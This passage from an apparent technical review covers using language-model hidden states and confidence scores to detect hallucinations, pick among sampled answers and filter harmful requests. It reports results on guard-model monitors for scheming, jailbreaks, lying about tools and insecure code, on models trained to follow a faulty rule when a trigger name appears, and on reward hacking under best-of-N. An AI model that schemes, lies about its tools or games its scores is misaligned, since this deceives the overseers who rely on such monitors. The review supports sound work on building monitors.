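Suppose there are three answers, each with a vector of length 1. If the vectors are identical, the eigenvalues are about 3, 0.001 and 0.001, and E is −4.24. If two are identical and the third is at right angles to them, E is −2.07. If all three are at right angles to each other, every eigenvalue is about 1 and E is about 0. A higher E means that the answers point in more varied directions, which Chen, Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the model is making things up.

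This method resembles semantic entropy but needs no second model to decide which answers mean the same thing. It still misses errors the model repeats consistently. Chen, Liu and colleagues tried to reduce such errors by capping the most extreme values in the model's second-to-last layer during generation, on the theory that these values make it overconfident.

In experiments on three older models, EigenScore beat perplexity and a measure of word overlap between samples on three of four question sets. But those results depended on how the researchers decided which answers were correct. In the main experiments, they used ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words an answer shares with a reference answer. A correct answer written as a full sentence can fail this test because it is longer than the reference.

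*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) repeated the comparison on newer models, with GPT-4o mini judging whether each answer was correct. People also marked 200 of the answers, chosen to include many on which GPT-4o mini and ROUGE disagreed. GPT-4o mini's agreement with the human marks was 0.723, compared with 0.142 for ROUGE. Average AUROCs over three question sets changed as follows.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE | Llama 3.1 8B, judge | Mistral 7B, ROUGE | Mistral 7B, judge |
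|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |

EigenScore no longer outperformed semantic entropy on either model. Simple statistics such as average answer length performed about as well as the elaborate scores, so part of EigenScore's earlier success may have come from detecting long answers that ROUGE had wrongly marked as errors.

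Generating ten answers also takes a lot of compute. LogDet, a covariance score that needs only one, was close to chance under the new judge, at 0.520 for Llama and 0.544 for Mistral. *D-Score* (2026), a more recent single-pass score, compares the largest singular value of the hidden states with the others to estimate how many directions those states effectively occupy.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

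A more ambitious use of the same statistics is to detect when a model gives an acceptable-looking answer for the wrong reason. In mechanistic anomaly detection, researchers record a model's internal activity on cases they trust, fit a statistical description to it and flag any activity that doesn't fit. They don't need to know what the bad behaviour is or what triggers it.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested whether hidden states can flag unusual outputs in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The detectors learned only from easy questions with names from Alice's group, then had to tell the two groups apart on hard questions with new names. An earlier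 version of the test used only two names, so a detector could succeed by recognising the name. Adding more names made most of the tasks harder.

The best detectors were almost perfect on arithmetic, but results on other tasks were much less consistent. On a sentiment task, the average AUROC over all detectors was 0.488 for Mistral and 0.528 for Llama, although Llama had clearly learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name. Across all tasks, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama.

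Hoping that causal information would help, the researchers estimated how much altering each attention head's output would change the answer, then searched those estimates for anomalies. With the Mahalanobis distance, this method scored 0.827 on Mistral but only 0.639 on Llama. An earlier report from the same group, EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, found that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat detectors that used activations alone.

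Scoring a batch of unlabelled test questions together worked better, averaging 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. But the batch must already contain some of the bad behaviour, so the method is little help if the first instance could do serious damage.

EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* partly explains why Llama was harder. It reports that detection worked well when the average activations in Alice and Bob contexts were far apart, and in Llama they were closer together. A developer can't measure that gap without examples of the bad behaviour, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

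### Comparison with trained detectors

Trained probes are still clearly better than the Mahalanobis distance when labelled examples of the harm are available. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tested both on six models, including gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 26B, for recognising harmful requests, hateful language and attempts to get round a model's safety training. The Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs from 0.756 to 0.914, and a linear probe had AUROCs from 0.972 to 0.993. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the distance caught 26 to 64 per cent of the unsafe cases and the probe caught 88 to 96 per cent.

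Chen, Kur and colleagues also propose clustering safe examples by their sparse autoencoder features and scoring text by its distance to the nearest cluster, using only the most frequently active features. This score reached an AUROC of 0.937 on Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.913 for the Mahalanobis distance. However, when they added harmless text from two unfamiliar sources, its AUROC on the six models fell to between 0.265 and 0.750. It was below 0.5 on three of them, meaning that harmless but unfamiliar text tended to score as more suspicious than harmful text.

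Chen, Kur and colleagues fixed this with a few labels. They adjusted the scores in each cluster using 1 per cent of the unsafe data and 1 per cent of the unfamiliar harmless data, which raised the AUROC to between 0.962 and 0.986, about level with the linear probe. That is an impressive gain from so few examples, but the method now uses labels, and they come from the same kinds of harm as the test.

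The better argument for unlabelled scores is that they may catch harms missing from the training labels. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained a guard model, a language model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that excluded seven kinds of failure. They added a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance to its score. The results below are for a false positive rate of 1 per cent on familiar, safe conversations.

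| Share of unsafe conversations caught | Guard model | Guard model and distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of harm | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Average of all seven unfamiliar kinds | 31.3% | 38.1% |

The gain is useful, especially for jailbreaks, but both systems miss nearly all the insecure code and the lies about tools. The combined system also flagged 98.4 per cent of the safe conversations that Feng and colleagues translated into Swahili, whereas the guard model alone flagged none. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the examples of ordinary text cut this to 7.6 per cent without reducing the share of failures caught. A developer can therefore correct such mistakes with a few examples, but only after noticing them, and each new language or topic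 may need its own correction.

For factual errors, methods based on hidden states may add less to the signals already available from a model's output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined those signals into one strong baseline. Adding hidden states then raised the AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

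### Unusual is not the same as wrong

These detectors measure whether an activation is unusual, but a user wants to know whether an answer is wrong or harmful. The Swahili conversations, for example, were unusual but safe. Ren and colleagues also point out that summaries of articles from unfamiliar news publishers may still be good enough to show, and a system that abstained on everything unfamiliar would withhold them all.

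Missed false answers are harder to correct than false alarms. A plainly worded question about a popular misconception can produce a typical activation and a false answer. Collecting more ordinary text doesn't help, because the misconception is common in that text too.

An unfamiliar input may not have an unusual activation. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the training task didn't require the classifier to learn what separates dogs from cats. In larger classifiers, keeping only the most informative directions raised the AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image worked poorly for another, so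 choosing them requires knowing which kind to look for.

Language models learn from much broader data, so their activations may preserve more of these distinctions. But Feng and colleagues found a similar overlap in their guard model. Extremely flattering replies and replies that tried to control the user lay mostly along the same line in activation space as familiar safe and unsafe conversations. The distance added less for these replies than for failures that lay further away.

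## Can internal signals pick the best of several answers?

Best-of-N samples several answers and returns the one with the highest score, so the user still gets an answer when a filter would have withheld a low-confidence one. The score usually comes from a reward model, a separate network that rates answers and may need as many parameters as the language model. Scoring answers with internal signals takes much less compute.

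### Selecting and voting

The method to beat is majority voting, also called self-consistency, which returns the final answer that the most samples reach. It uses no score at all. Confidence-weighted voting combines the two ideas by giving each answer a the total

V(a) = Σ C_t,

where the sum runs over the samples t that end in answer a, and C_t is the confidence score of sample t.

Suppose a model answers a maths problem six times. Three samples end in 12, with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Two end in 15, with scores of 0.8 each, and one ends in 20, with a score of 0.9. Majority voting returns 12, weighted voting returns 15 (a total of 1.6, compared with 1.5 for 12 and 0.9 for 20), and best-of-N returns 20.

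Voting only works when software can match the final answers, such as numbers or names, so it can't choose between six different programs or essays. Best-of-N can rank any answers that have scores. None of these methods can exceed the oracle accuracy, which is the share of questions with at least one correct sample.

### Self-certainty

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed a score that uses the whole next-token distribution:

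self-certainty = −(1/nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ ln(V · pᵢⱼ).

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, V is the size of the vocabulary, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of vocabulary token j at position i. The formula measures how far the distribution at each position is from a uniform distribution, which scores zero, and averages the result over the answer.

Self-certainty depends heavily on how close to zero the probabilities of unlikely tokens are. For example, in a three-token vocabulary, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give a self-certainty of 0.32. Changing them to 0.7, 0.299 and 0.001 raises it to 1.73, although the top token is no more likely than before. The entropy falls only from 0.80 to 0.62.

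Kang and colleagues found that using perplexity to choose between answers favoured long answers and samples that never reached an answer, for example because the text had started repeating itself. Self-certainty hardly varied with length and gave low scores to samples without an answer, but it performed worse than majority voting when used alone.

Their best method, Borda voting, combines the two. It ranks the N samples by self-certainty and gives the sample at rank r

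v(r) = (N − r + 1)^p

votes for its final answer. With p = 0, this is majority voting. With eight samples and p = 1.2, the top sample has 12.1 votes and the last has one. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, and the average covers four benchmarks in maths and code reasoning, each with a small and a large number of samples.

| Method | Accuracy on MATH, 64 samples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
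| First valid answer | 49.1% | 47.9% |
| Self-certainty alone | 56.7% | 52.7% |
| Majority voting | 63.4% | 56.2% |
| Borda voting, p = 1.2 | 64.1% | 56.5% |

Adding self-certainty to the vote gained less than a percentage point, and the best value of p changed with the number of samples. The score is more useful where voting is impossible. Kang and colleagues tested two models on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, and for both, choosing by self-certainty beat taking the model's single most likely output.

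### Filtering and early stopping

Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer, and an average over such a long text can hide a short passage where the reasoning went wrong. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, therefore look for the least confident passage. Their method, DeepConf, starts with a confidence score for each token position:

C = −(1/k) Σ ln P(j),

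where the sum covers the k most likely tokens. It may seem odd that low probabilities raise the score. But if one token has nearly all the probability, the others in the top k have very little, so their negative logarithms are large. With k = 3, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 1.42, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.08.

DeepConf averages C over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens. The score for a whole reasoning trace can be its lowest window average, the mean of the lowest tenth of those averages, or the average over its last 2,048 tokens, which Fu and colleagues call tail confidence. The system then keeps only the highest-scoring 10 or 90 per cent of traces and takes a vote among their answers, weighted by confidence.

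The table gives some results for 512 traces per question. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions. The unfiltered weighted vote uses average confidence over the whole trace.

| Model and benchmark | One trace | Majority vote | Weighted vote, no filter | Top 10% by tail confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 80.6% | 85.3% | 85.7% | 89.4% |
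| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Weighting the votes made almost no difference, and keeping 90 per cent of the traces gave results close to majority voting in most cases. The large gains came from keeping only 10 per cent. This is also riskier, as the last row shows, because the filter removes the correct traces if the model is most confident in its wrong ones. Fu and colleagues recommend keeping 90 per cent when this is a concern.

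The gains were also measured on few problems. AIME and HMMT have 30 each, so the rise from 97.0 to 99.9 per cent amounts to about one problem. Fu and colleagues averaged over 64 runs, but every run drew its traces from the same pool of 4,096 per problem. Averaging reduces the noise from sampling traces but doesn't reduce the noise from having so few problems.

DeepConf can also save computation by stopping weak traces early. For each question, it first generates 16 complete traces and uses their lowest-window scores to set a threshold. In the strict version, only the top 10 per cent of those traces reach the threshold, so it depends on one or two traces. Each later trace stops as soon as its current window falls below the threshold. Sampling ends when one answer has 95 per cent of the weighted vote, or after 512 traces.

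For gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, the strict version generated 84.7 per cent fewer tokens (49 million instead of 323 million), and accuracy rose from 97.1 to 97.9 per cent. On HMMT, it generated 76.2 per cent fewer tokens, and accuracy fell from 92.8 to 92.0 per cent. Some of this saving comes from the rule that ends sampling once the votes agree, which would also work with ordinary majority voting.

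### Does confidence track reasoning or fluency?

A high confidence score might mean that each step follows from the last, or only that each sentence reads like ordinary mathematical prose. An example from Kang and colleagues supports the first reading. In a solution to a quadratic equation, a mistake in the first step lowered self-certainty on the later steps, even though the calculations in those steps were correct. If this is typical, the score should be worse at choosing answers when it is computed without the earlier steps.

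Kim and Kim (2026) tested this in *Reasoning or Fluency?* on three small models and five benchmarks. They sampled ten answers to each question, broke the links between the steps in several ways and recomputed the scores. The candidate answers stayed the same, so any change in accuracy came from which one was selected. The table averages over the benchmarks and three scores: self-certainty, entropy and average log-probability.

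| How they computed the scores | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the full trace | 51.8% | 32.0% | 32.4% |
| On each sentence separately, with the question | 50.0% | 29.7% | 32.1% |
| On each sentence separately, without the question | 49.4% | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| On shuffled sentences | 50.1% | 30.1% | 34.6% |
| With a much smaller model | 46.7% | 28.3% | 30.7% |

Most of the drops are small, and Kim and Kim conclude that the scores mainly measure local fluency. But the averages include some larger drops. Context clearly helped on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Qwen's accuracy fell from 52.0 to 42.9 per cent when the scores ignored both the question and the earlier sentences. It fell to 32.8 per cent when the smaller model computed them.

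Disruption can also have little effect on a score because the score was already poor at identifying correct answers, so losing information can't make it much worse. For Phi on GPQA-Diamond, selecting answers by their full-trace scores gave a correct one 21.7 per cent of the time, below the 23.9 per cent that Kim and Kim give for an average sample.

The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. Kim and Kim give Phi's loss from separating the sentences as 6.9 per cent in the text, but their table shows a drop of 0.2 points. They also propose a score that subtracts half of the separate-sentence score from the ordinary one to isolate the contribution of the links between steps. They report an average gain of 0.39 points over self-certainty, but the table for this score shows lower accuracy on all five benchmarks. The experiments give some reason to doubt that confidence reflects sound reasoning,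 but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how much it reflects fluency.

### A calibrated probe that chooses badly

A probe trained on correct and incorrect answers might do better than these formulas. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tested one on two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They took 1,000 questions from each of four factual question sets and sampled ten answers per question. Their linear probe reads the activation of the last token before the final answer, after the model has finished reasoning. They trained it on answers to 10,000 other questions from TriviaQA, one of the four sets, so the other three test how well it transfers. Another language model marked the answers, and people checked 700 of its marks.

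The probe was far better calibrated than the confidence Qwen3-14B stated in its text:

| Question set | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 0.661 | 0.075 |

Xi and colleagues then used the probe for best-of-N, returning the sample with the highest score. Its accuracy was close to that of majority voting and far below oracle accuracy, whichever layer they probed and however many samples they drew.

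This is because the probe mostly detects which questions the model can answer. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, getting question A right nine times and question B right once. A probe that gives every answer to A a score of 0.9 and every answer to B a score of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated.

Its AUROC over all 20 answers is also high. The ten correct and ten wrong answers make 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the correct answer comes from A and the wrong one from B, so the correct answer scores higher. In 18 pairs, both answers come from the same question and tie, and each tie counts as half a success. In the last pair, the wrong answer comes from A and the correct one from B, so the wrong answer scores higher. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90.

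Yet the probe can't choose between two answers to the same question, because it always gives them the same score. A random choice is right nine times in ten on A and one time in ten on B, or half the time on average. Majority voting is also right half the time if the wrong answers to B agree, since it always gets A right and B wrong. The oracle accuracy is 100 per cent, because both questions have at least one correct sample.

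Best-of-N chooses among answers to the same question, so Xi and colleagues computed a within-question AUROC, which compares correct answers only with wrong answers to that question. It was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral, no better than scoring each answer by how often it appeared among the samples. The AUROC over all questions was 0.07 to 0.24 higher, depending on the set.

Best-of-N selection is harder than these pairwise comparisons because the correct answer may have to outrank many wrong ones. If the scores of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with a within-question AUROC of 0.650 would pick the only correct answer out of ten about 21 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a random choice.

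A probe with a strong AUROC in selective answering may therefore be nearly useless for best-of-N. Its score may mostly reflect how hard each question is, which helps a system decide which questions to leave unanswered but not which of several answers to pick. A single AUROC pooled over many questions can't show whether the score also separates right from wrong answers to the same question.

### Teaching the model to state the probe's score

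Xi and colleagues used the probe to supply confidence scores rather than to select answers. Most commercial models give users only text, so the researchers taught the model to state the probe's score in its output, a method they call Probe-SD. They sampled 20 answers to each training question and replaced the confidence stated in each with the probe's score, both in the reasoning and next to the final answer.

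In one example, Qwen answered that York was the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The correct answer is Glasgow. The probe's score was 0.665, so the confidence was lowered to 66 in the training text. The wrong answer stayed, because the method corrects only the confidence.

Changing the number can make a text contradict itself, such as by leaving "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35. A second language model therefore rated how well the wording matched the number, and Xi and colleagues kept only texts with the top rating. They then fine-tuned the base version of the same model, from before its reasoning training, on 10,000 of these texts.

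| Source of Qwen3-14B's confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, average of other three sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Original, rescaled using TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.274 |
| Training on the share of correct samples | 0.093 | 0.227 |
| Training on the probe's score for each answer | 0.024 | 0.113 |
| Training on the probe's average score for each question | 0.012 | 0.099 |

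The last row fits the selection results. Averaging over all the answers to a question removes any information about which one is right, and calibration improved slightly. Training on the same texts with the original confidence figures left the ECE on the other three sets at 0.522, so nearly all the improvement came from the new confidence figures.

The model learned more from the probe's scores than from the share of correct samples, which is surprising because that share was the more accurate estimate for the training questions. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model can learn to reproduce the probe's score from its own hidden state, whereas the observed share also contains variation that the hidden state doesn't encode and that the model can only memorise question by question. To test what made the difference, they used the observed shares as the confidence values in the training texts,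 but reassigned them in the order of the probe's scores. This reduced the ECE on the other sets from about 0.23 to 0.145. Using the probe's values in the order of the observed shares did not reduce it at all.

A rival method, ConfTuner, trains only the final confidence figure. It had a higher AUROC than Probe-SD on the other three sets (0.815 compared with 0.783) but a slightly worse ECE of 0.125. When a response stated a confidence both during the reasoning and at the end, the two differed by more than 20 points in 28.0 per cent of cases for ConfTuner and 0.1 per cent for Probe-SD.

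Probe-SD does not solve the problem of consistent errors. Xi and colleagues also asked multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe's score still averaged 0.67, and the trained model's confidence also stayed high. The experiments cover questions with short, checkable answers and models of up to 14 billion parameters. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its scores no longer matched how likely the answers were to be correct.

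### Reward-like signals in hidden states

Other researchers have trained scores specifically for choosing between answers. SWIFT, the method in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025), computes a reward and a gate from each token's hidden state. The reward is multiplied by the gate, which sets how much it counts. The largest and smallest results tended to fall on numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "answer" and "boxed". The researchers interpret this as a sign that SWIFT can identify the key parts of the reasoning, though it could also reflect how the language model formats its final answers. SWIFT has to be trained separately for each language model, but its network is small and needs little data.

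Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for where such information lies in the hidden state. They trained a small network to predict, from one layer's activation, whether the model would answer correctly. They then removed all but the inputs with the largest weights, and the network kept its accuracy with fewer than 1 per cent of the activation's entries. Xu and colleagues call these entries "value neurons", by analogy with brain cells that track expected reward.

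These entries predicted success before the model wrote anything, with an average AUROC of 0.67 over four models and two benchmarks. Stated confidence reached 0.52, and a linear probe on the whole activation reached 0.60. However, question length alone reached 0.62, and for Qwen3.5-0.8B it beat the value neurons on both benchmarks. Like the probe of Xi and colleagues, this score may largely reflect how hard the question is.

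A second set of entries, which Xu and colleagues call "dopamine neurons", is more promising for selection because it tracks changes during an answer. To create training labels, they stopped the model after each paragraph, let it finish the answer several times and recorded the share of correct results, V. The label for paragraph t is the temporal-difference error

δ_t = γV_t − V_(t−1),

where γ is a discount factor. With γ = 1, a paragraph that raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8 has a label of 0.4, and one that lowers it from 0.8 to 0.4 has a label of −0.4. Subtracting the earlier value means that an easy question does not get a high label merely for being easy.

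The model wrote four candidates for each paragraph and continued from the one with the highest probe score. This gave an average accuracy of 72.3 per cent on MATH-500 across three models, compared with 66.1 per cent for picking candidates at random and 65.0 per cent for majority voting. Asking the model how likely each candidate was to be correct gave 67.3 per cent. The gain over majority voting was 6.7 points for one Qwen model but 0.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Xu and colleagues also trained the probe on MATH-500 and reported results from its best layer, so the result needs confirmation on other kinds of problem.

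### Over-selection

If a score were perfect, drawing more samples could only help. With a flawed score, drawing more samples also makes it more likely that one of them will score higher than it should. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's answers are wrong but get the top score because of a scoring error. The chance of drawing at least one of them in N samples is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 10 per cent for ten samples, 63 per cent for 100 and 99 per cent for 512. Best-of-N returns such an answer whenever one appears. This is over-selection, a form of reward hacking.

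Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, sets out how far best-of-N can move a model's outputs from their original distribution. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. For n samples, a bound that Beirami and colleagues proved is

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

The bound grows slowly with n, but without limit. It is 2.50 nats for n = 32 and 5.24 nats for n = 512. A later section covers an experiment with hallucination probes that uses 32 samples.

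The bound limits how much the outputs can change, but not how much worse they can get. A small divergence can still be harmful if the change favours an error that was already fairly common. Wahi points out that a score that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so drawing more samples does no harm in that case.

Confidence scores have this problem too. When Kang and colleagues chose the final answer with the highest average self-certainty on MATH, accuracy fell from 46.9 per cent with eight samples to 32.9 per cent with 64. This is probably because an answer reached only once can win if it happens to score high, and larger samples contain more such answers. Voting helps because a rare answer needs more than one high score to win.

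Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured over-selection with a reward model and tested a remedy that uses its hidden states. They reasoned that a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. They therefore trained a small network to predict the reward model's activation at one layer, using ordinary answers to problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The network predicts badly when an answer is unusual, so they subtract its squared error from the reward r:

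r′ = r − λ‖P − T‖²,

where T is the actual activation, P is the prediction and λ sets the size of the penalty. They call this penalty "caution".

The table gives the best accuracy at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512. The answers come from Llama 3.2 3B.

| Score used to choose | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
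| Reward model with caution | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Caution only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The reward model's choices got worse on all three benchmarks as the number of samples grew. On BigBench-Hard, a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks, almost none were right at 512 samples. Caution greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard, although Yu and colleagues had trained it only on GSM8K. It worked less well when they trained it to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's own features. Accuracy on GSM8K at 512 samples then never exceeded 74.9 per cent, whatever the size of the penalty.

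On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, the penalty worked best without a reward model, when the system just returned the most ordinary-looking answer. This result reflects the weakness of this reward model as much as the strength of the penalty. An unusual but correct solution would receive the same penalty as an exploit, so the method suits tasks where good answers look alike.

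## How do probes filter requests and answers in deployed systems?

Unlike best-of-N, which only has to rank several answers to the same question, a filter has to judge each exchange by itself, and a company that wants to prevent misuse has to run it on nearly all its traffic. Google DeepMind has added probes to user-facing versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyber attacks. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic uses probes to flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user.

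Probes are attractive mainly because they add little to the cost of running a model. The usual alternative is a second language model that processes all the same text as the first. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) estimates that guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25 per cent to the cost. A probe reuses activations that the guarded model has already computed. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear probe on every layer needs one multiplication and one addition per number, or about 377,000 operations per token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares this with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters, more than 20,000 times as many.

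### From a score per token to one decision

A probe can score every token, but a filter needs one score for the whole text. The simplest choice is the mean:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n) / n,

where s_t is the probe's raw score, w·h + b, at token t.

Suppose a harmful passage has 20 tokens that score 6 each, and every other token scores −2. In a 40-token message, the mean is 2, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.88. In a 1,000-token text, the mean is −1.84 and the probability is 0.14. In a 900,000-token prompt, the mean is −1.9998, almost the same as the −2 of a harmless prompt. The mean falls because the same passage is averaged with more harmless text.

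Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reduced this problem with an exponential moving average:

E_t = α·s_t + (1 − α)·E_(t−1).

The score for the text is the highest value that E reaches. With α = 0.5, the four most recent tokens have 94 per cent of the weight. In the example, E rises from −2 to 2 after one harmful token, to 4 after two and to almost 6 after ten, however long the text is. A single odd token therefore has less effect than several in a row. When the researchers tested probes on prompts about biological weapons, the mean probe did worse than their smallest dedicated classifier, which needs 0.6 per cent as much computation as the guarded model. The moving-average probe performed between classifiers that need 2 and 9 per cent as much.

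An attention probe learns which tokens should count. It has two vectors, q and v, and computes

S = Σ exp(q·y_t)(v·y_t) / Σ exp(q·y_t).

Here y_t is the activation at token t, sometimes after a small network has transformed it. The product v·y_t is the token's score, and exp(q·y_t) is its weight. If q·y_t is 5 higher for harmful tokens than for ordinary ones, each harmful token has 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. The score for the 1,000-token text then rises from −1.84 to 4.0. But the score for the 900,000-token prompt is still −1.97, because the ordinary tokens together outweigh the 20 harmful ones by about 300 to 1. With learned weights, it takes a longer text to dilute the harmful tokens' effect on the score, but dilution still happens.

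The maximum of rolling means does prevent it. This method averages the scores in every window of, say, ten consecutive tokens and returns the highest average, which in the example is 6 at any length. But it is more likely to raise a false alarm on a longer text, which has more windows that could score high by accident. If this happens in one window in a million, a harmless text of 10,000 tokens has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59 per cent chance.

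The best method for combining information across tokens depends on how the evidence is spread through the text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on layer 31 of Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice, whether or not anyone means harm. They used conversations written by GPT-4o for training and six other datasets for testing. Attention probes and the plain mean were among the best methods, while the last token's score was consistently poor. The researchers suggest that judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation. Methods that take a maximum came close only on a set of medical dialogues, possibly because particular words reveal the stakes there.

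### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Cyber misuse is hard to filter because legitimate security work looks so similar. A student may ask how attackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach, and a programmer may ask a model to look for vulnerabilities in their own code. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to separate such requests from harmful ones. The training data included short prompts and conversations with several turns, but no long prompts, since including these made training 22 times as expensive. The paper still tested the probes on long prompts. The harmless ones contain whole code repositories and average more than 900,000 tokens.

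To compare designs by a single number, the researchers combined the error rates e on nine test sets:

error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The weight w is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. The researchers chose these weights because attacks are very rare and a filter should almost never interrupt ordinary users. They also used this formula to set each probe's threshold on a separate validation set of short prompts.

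| Classifier | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, maximum over single tokens | 43.97% | 8.35% | 0.0% | 21.93% |
| Attention probe, maximum of rolling means | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
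| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 2.04% |

On short attacks, the designs differ by about five percentage points. On long ones, the mean probe misses nearly all attacks and the attention probe misses most, as expected when a signal is diluted across many tokens. Taking the maximum over single tokens catches every long attack but also flags 44 per cent of the long harmless prompts. Averaging over ten tokens before taking the maximum avoids most of both kinds of error, and the researchers chose this design for their further experiments. It does almost as well as an attention probe trained on long prompts and takes much less compute to train.

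The last column is best read as a rough ranking. Applying the stated weights to the nine published rates gives 12.3 per cent for the mean linear probe, rather than the published 6.18, and about 8.45 per cent for the moving-average probe, rather than 8.63, which reverses their order. The recalculated totals for the other classifiers also differ from the published ones, and most are higher. The paper also states that one variant of the rolling-means probe outperforms all the language models, but its main table gives that variant an error of 2.50 per cent, compared with 2.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

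No design was best on every test. The selected probe missed 26 per cent of multi-turn attacks, compared with 5 per cent for the linear probe with a moving average. But the linear probe also flagged 75 per cent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, while the selected probe flagged 11 per cent. A developer who expects mostly long conversations about security might reasonably choose a different design from one who expects mostly code.

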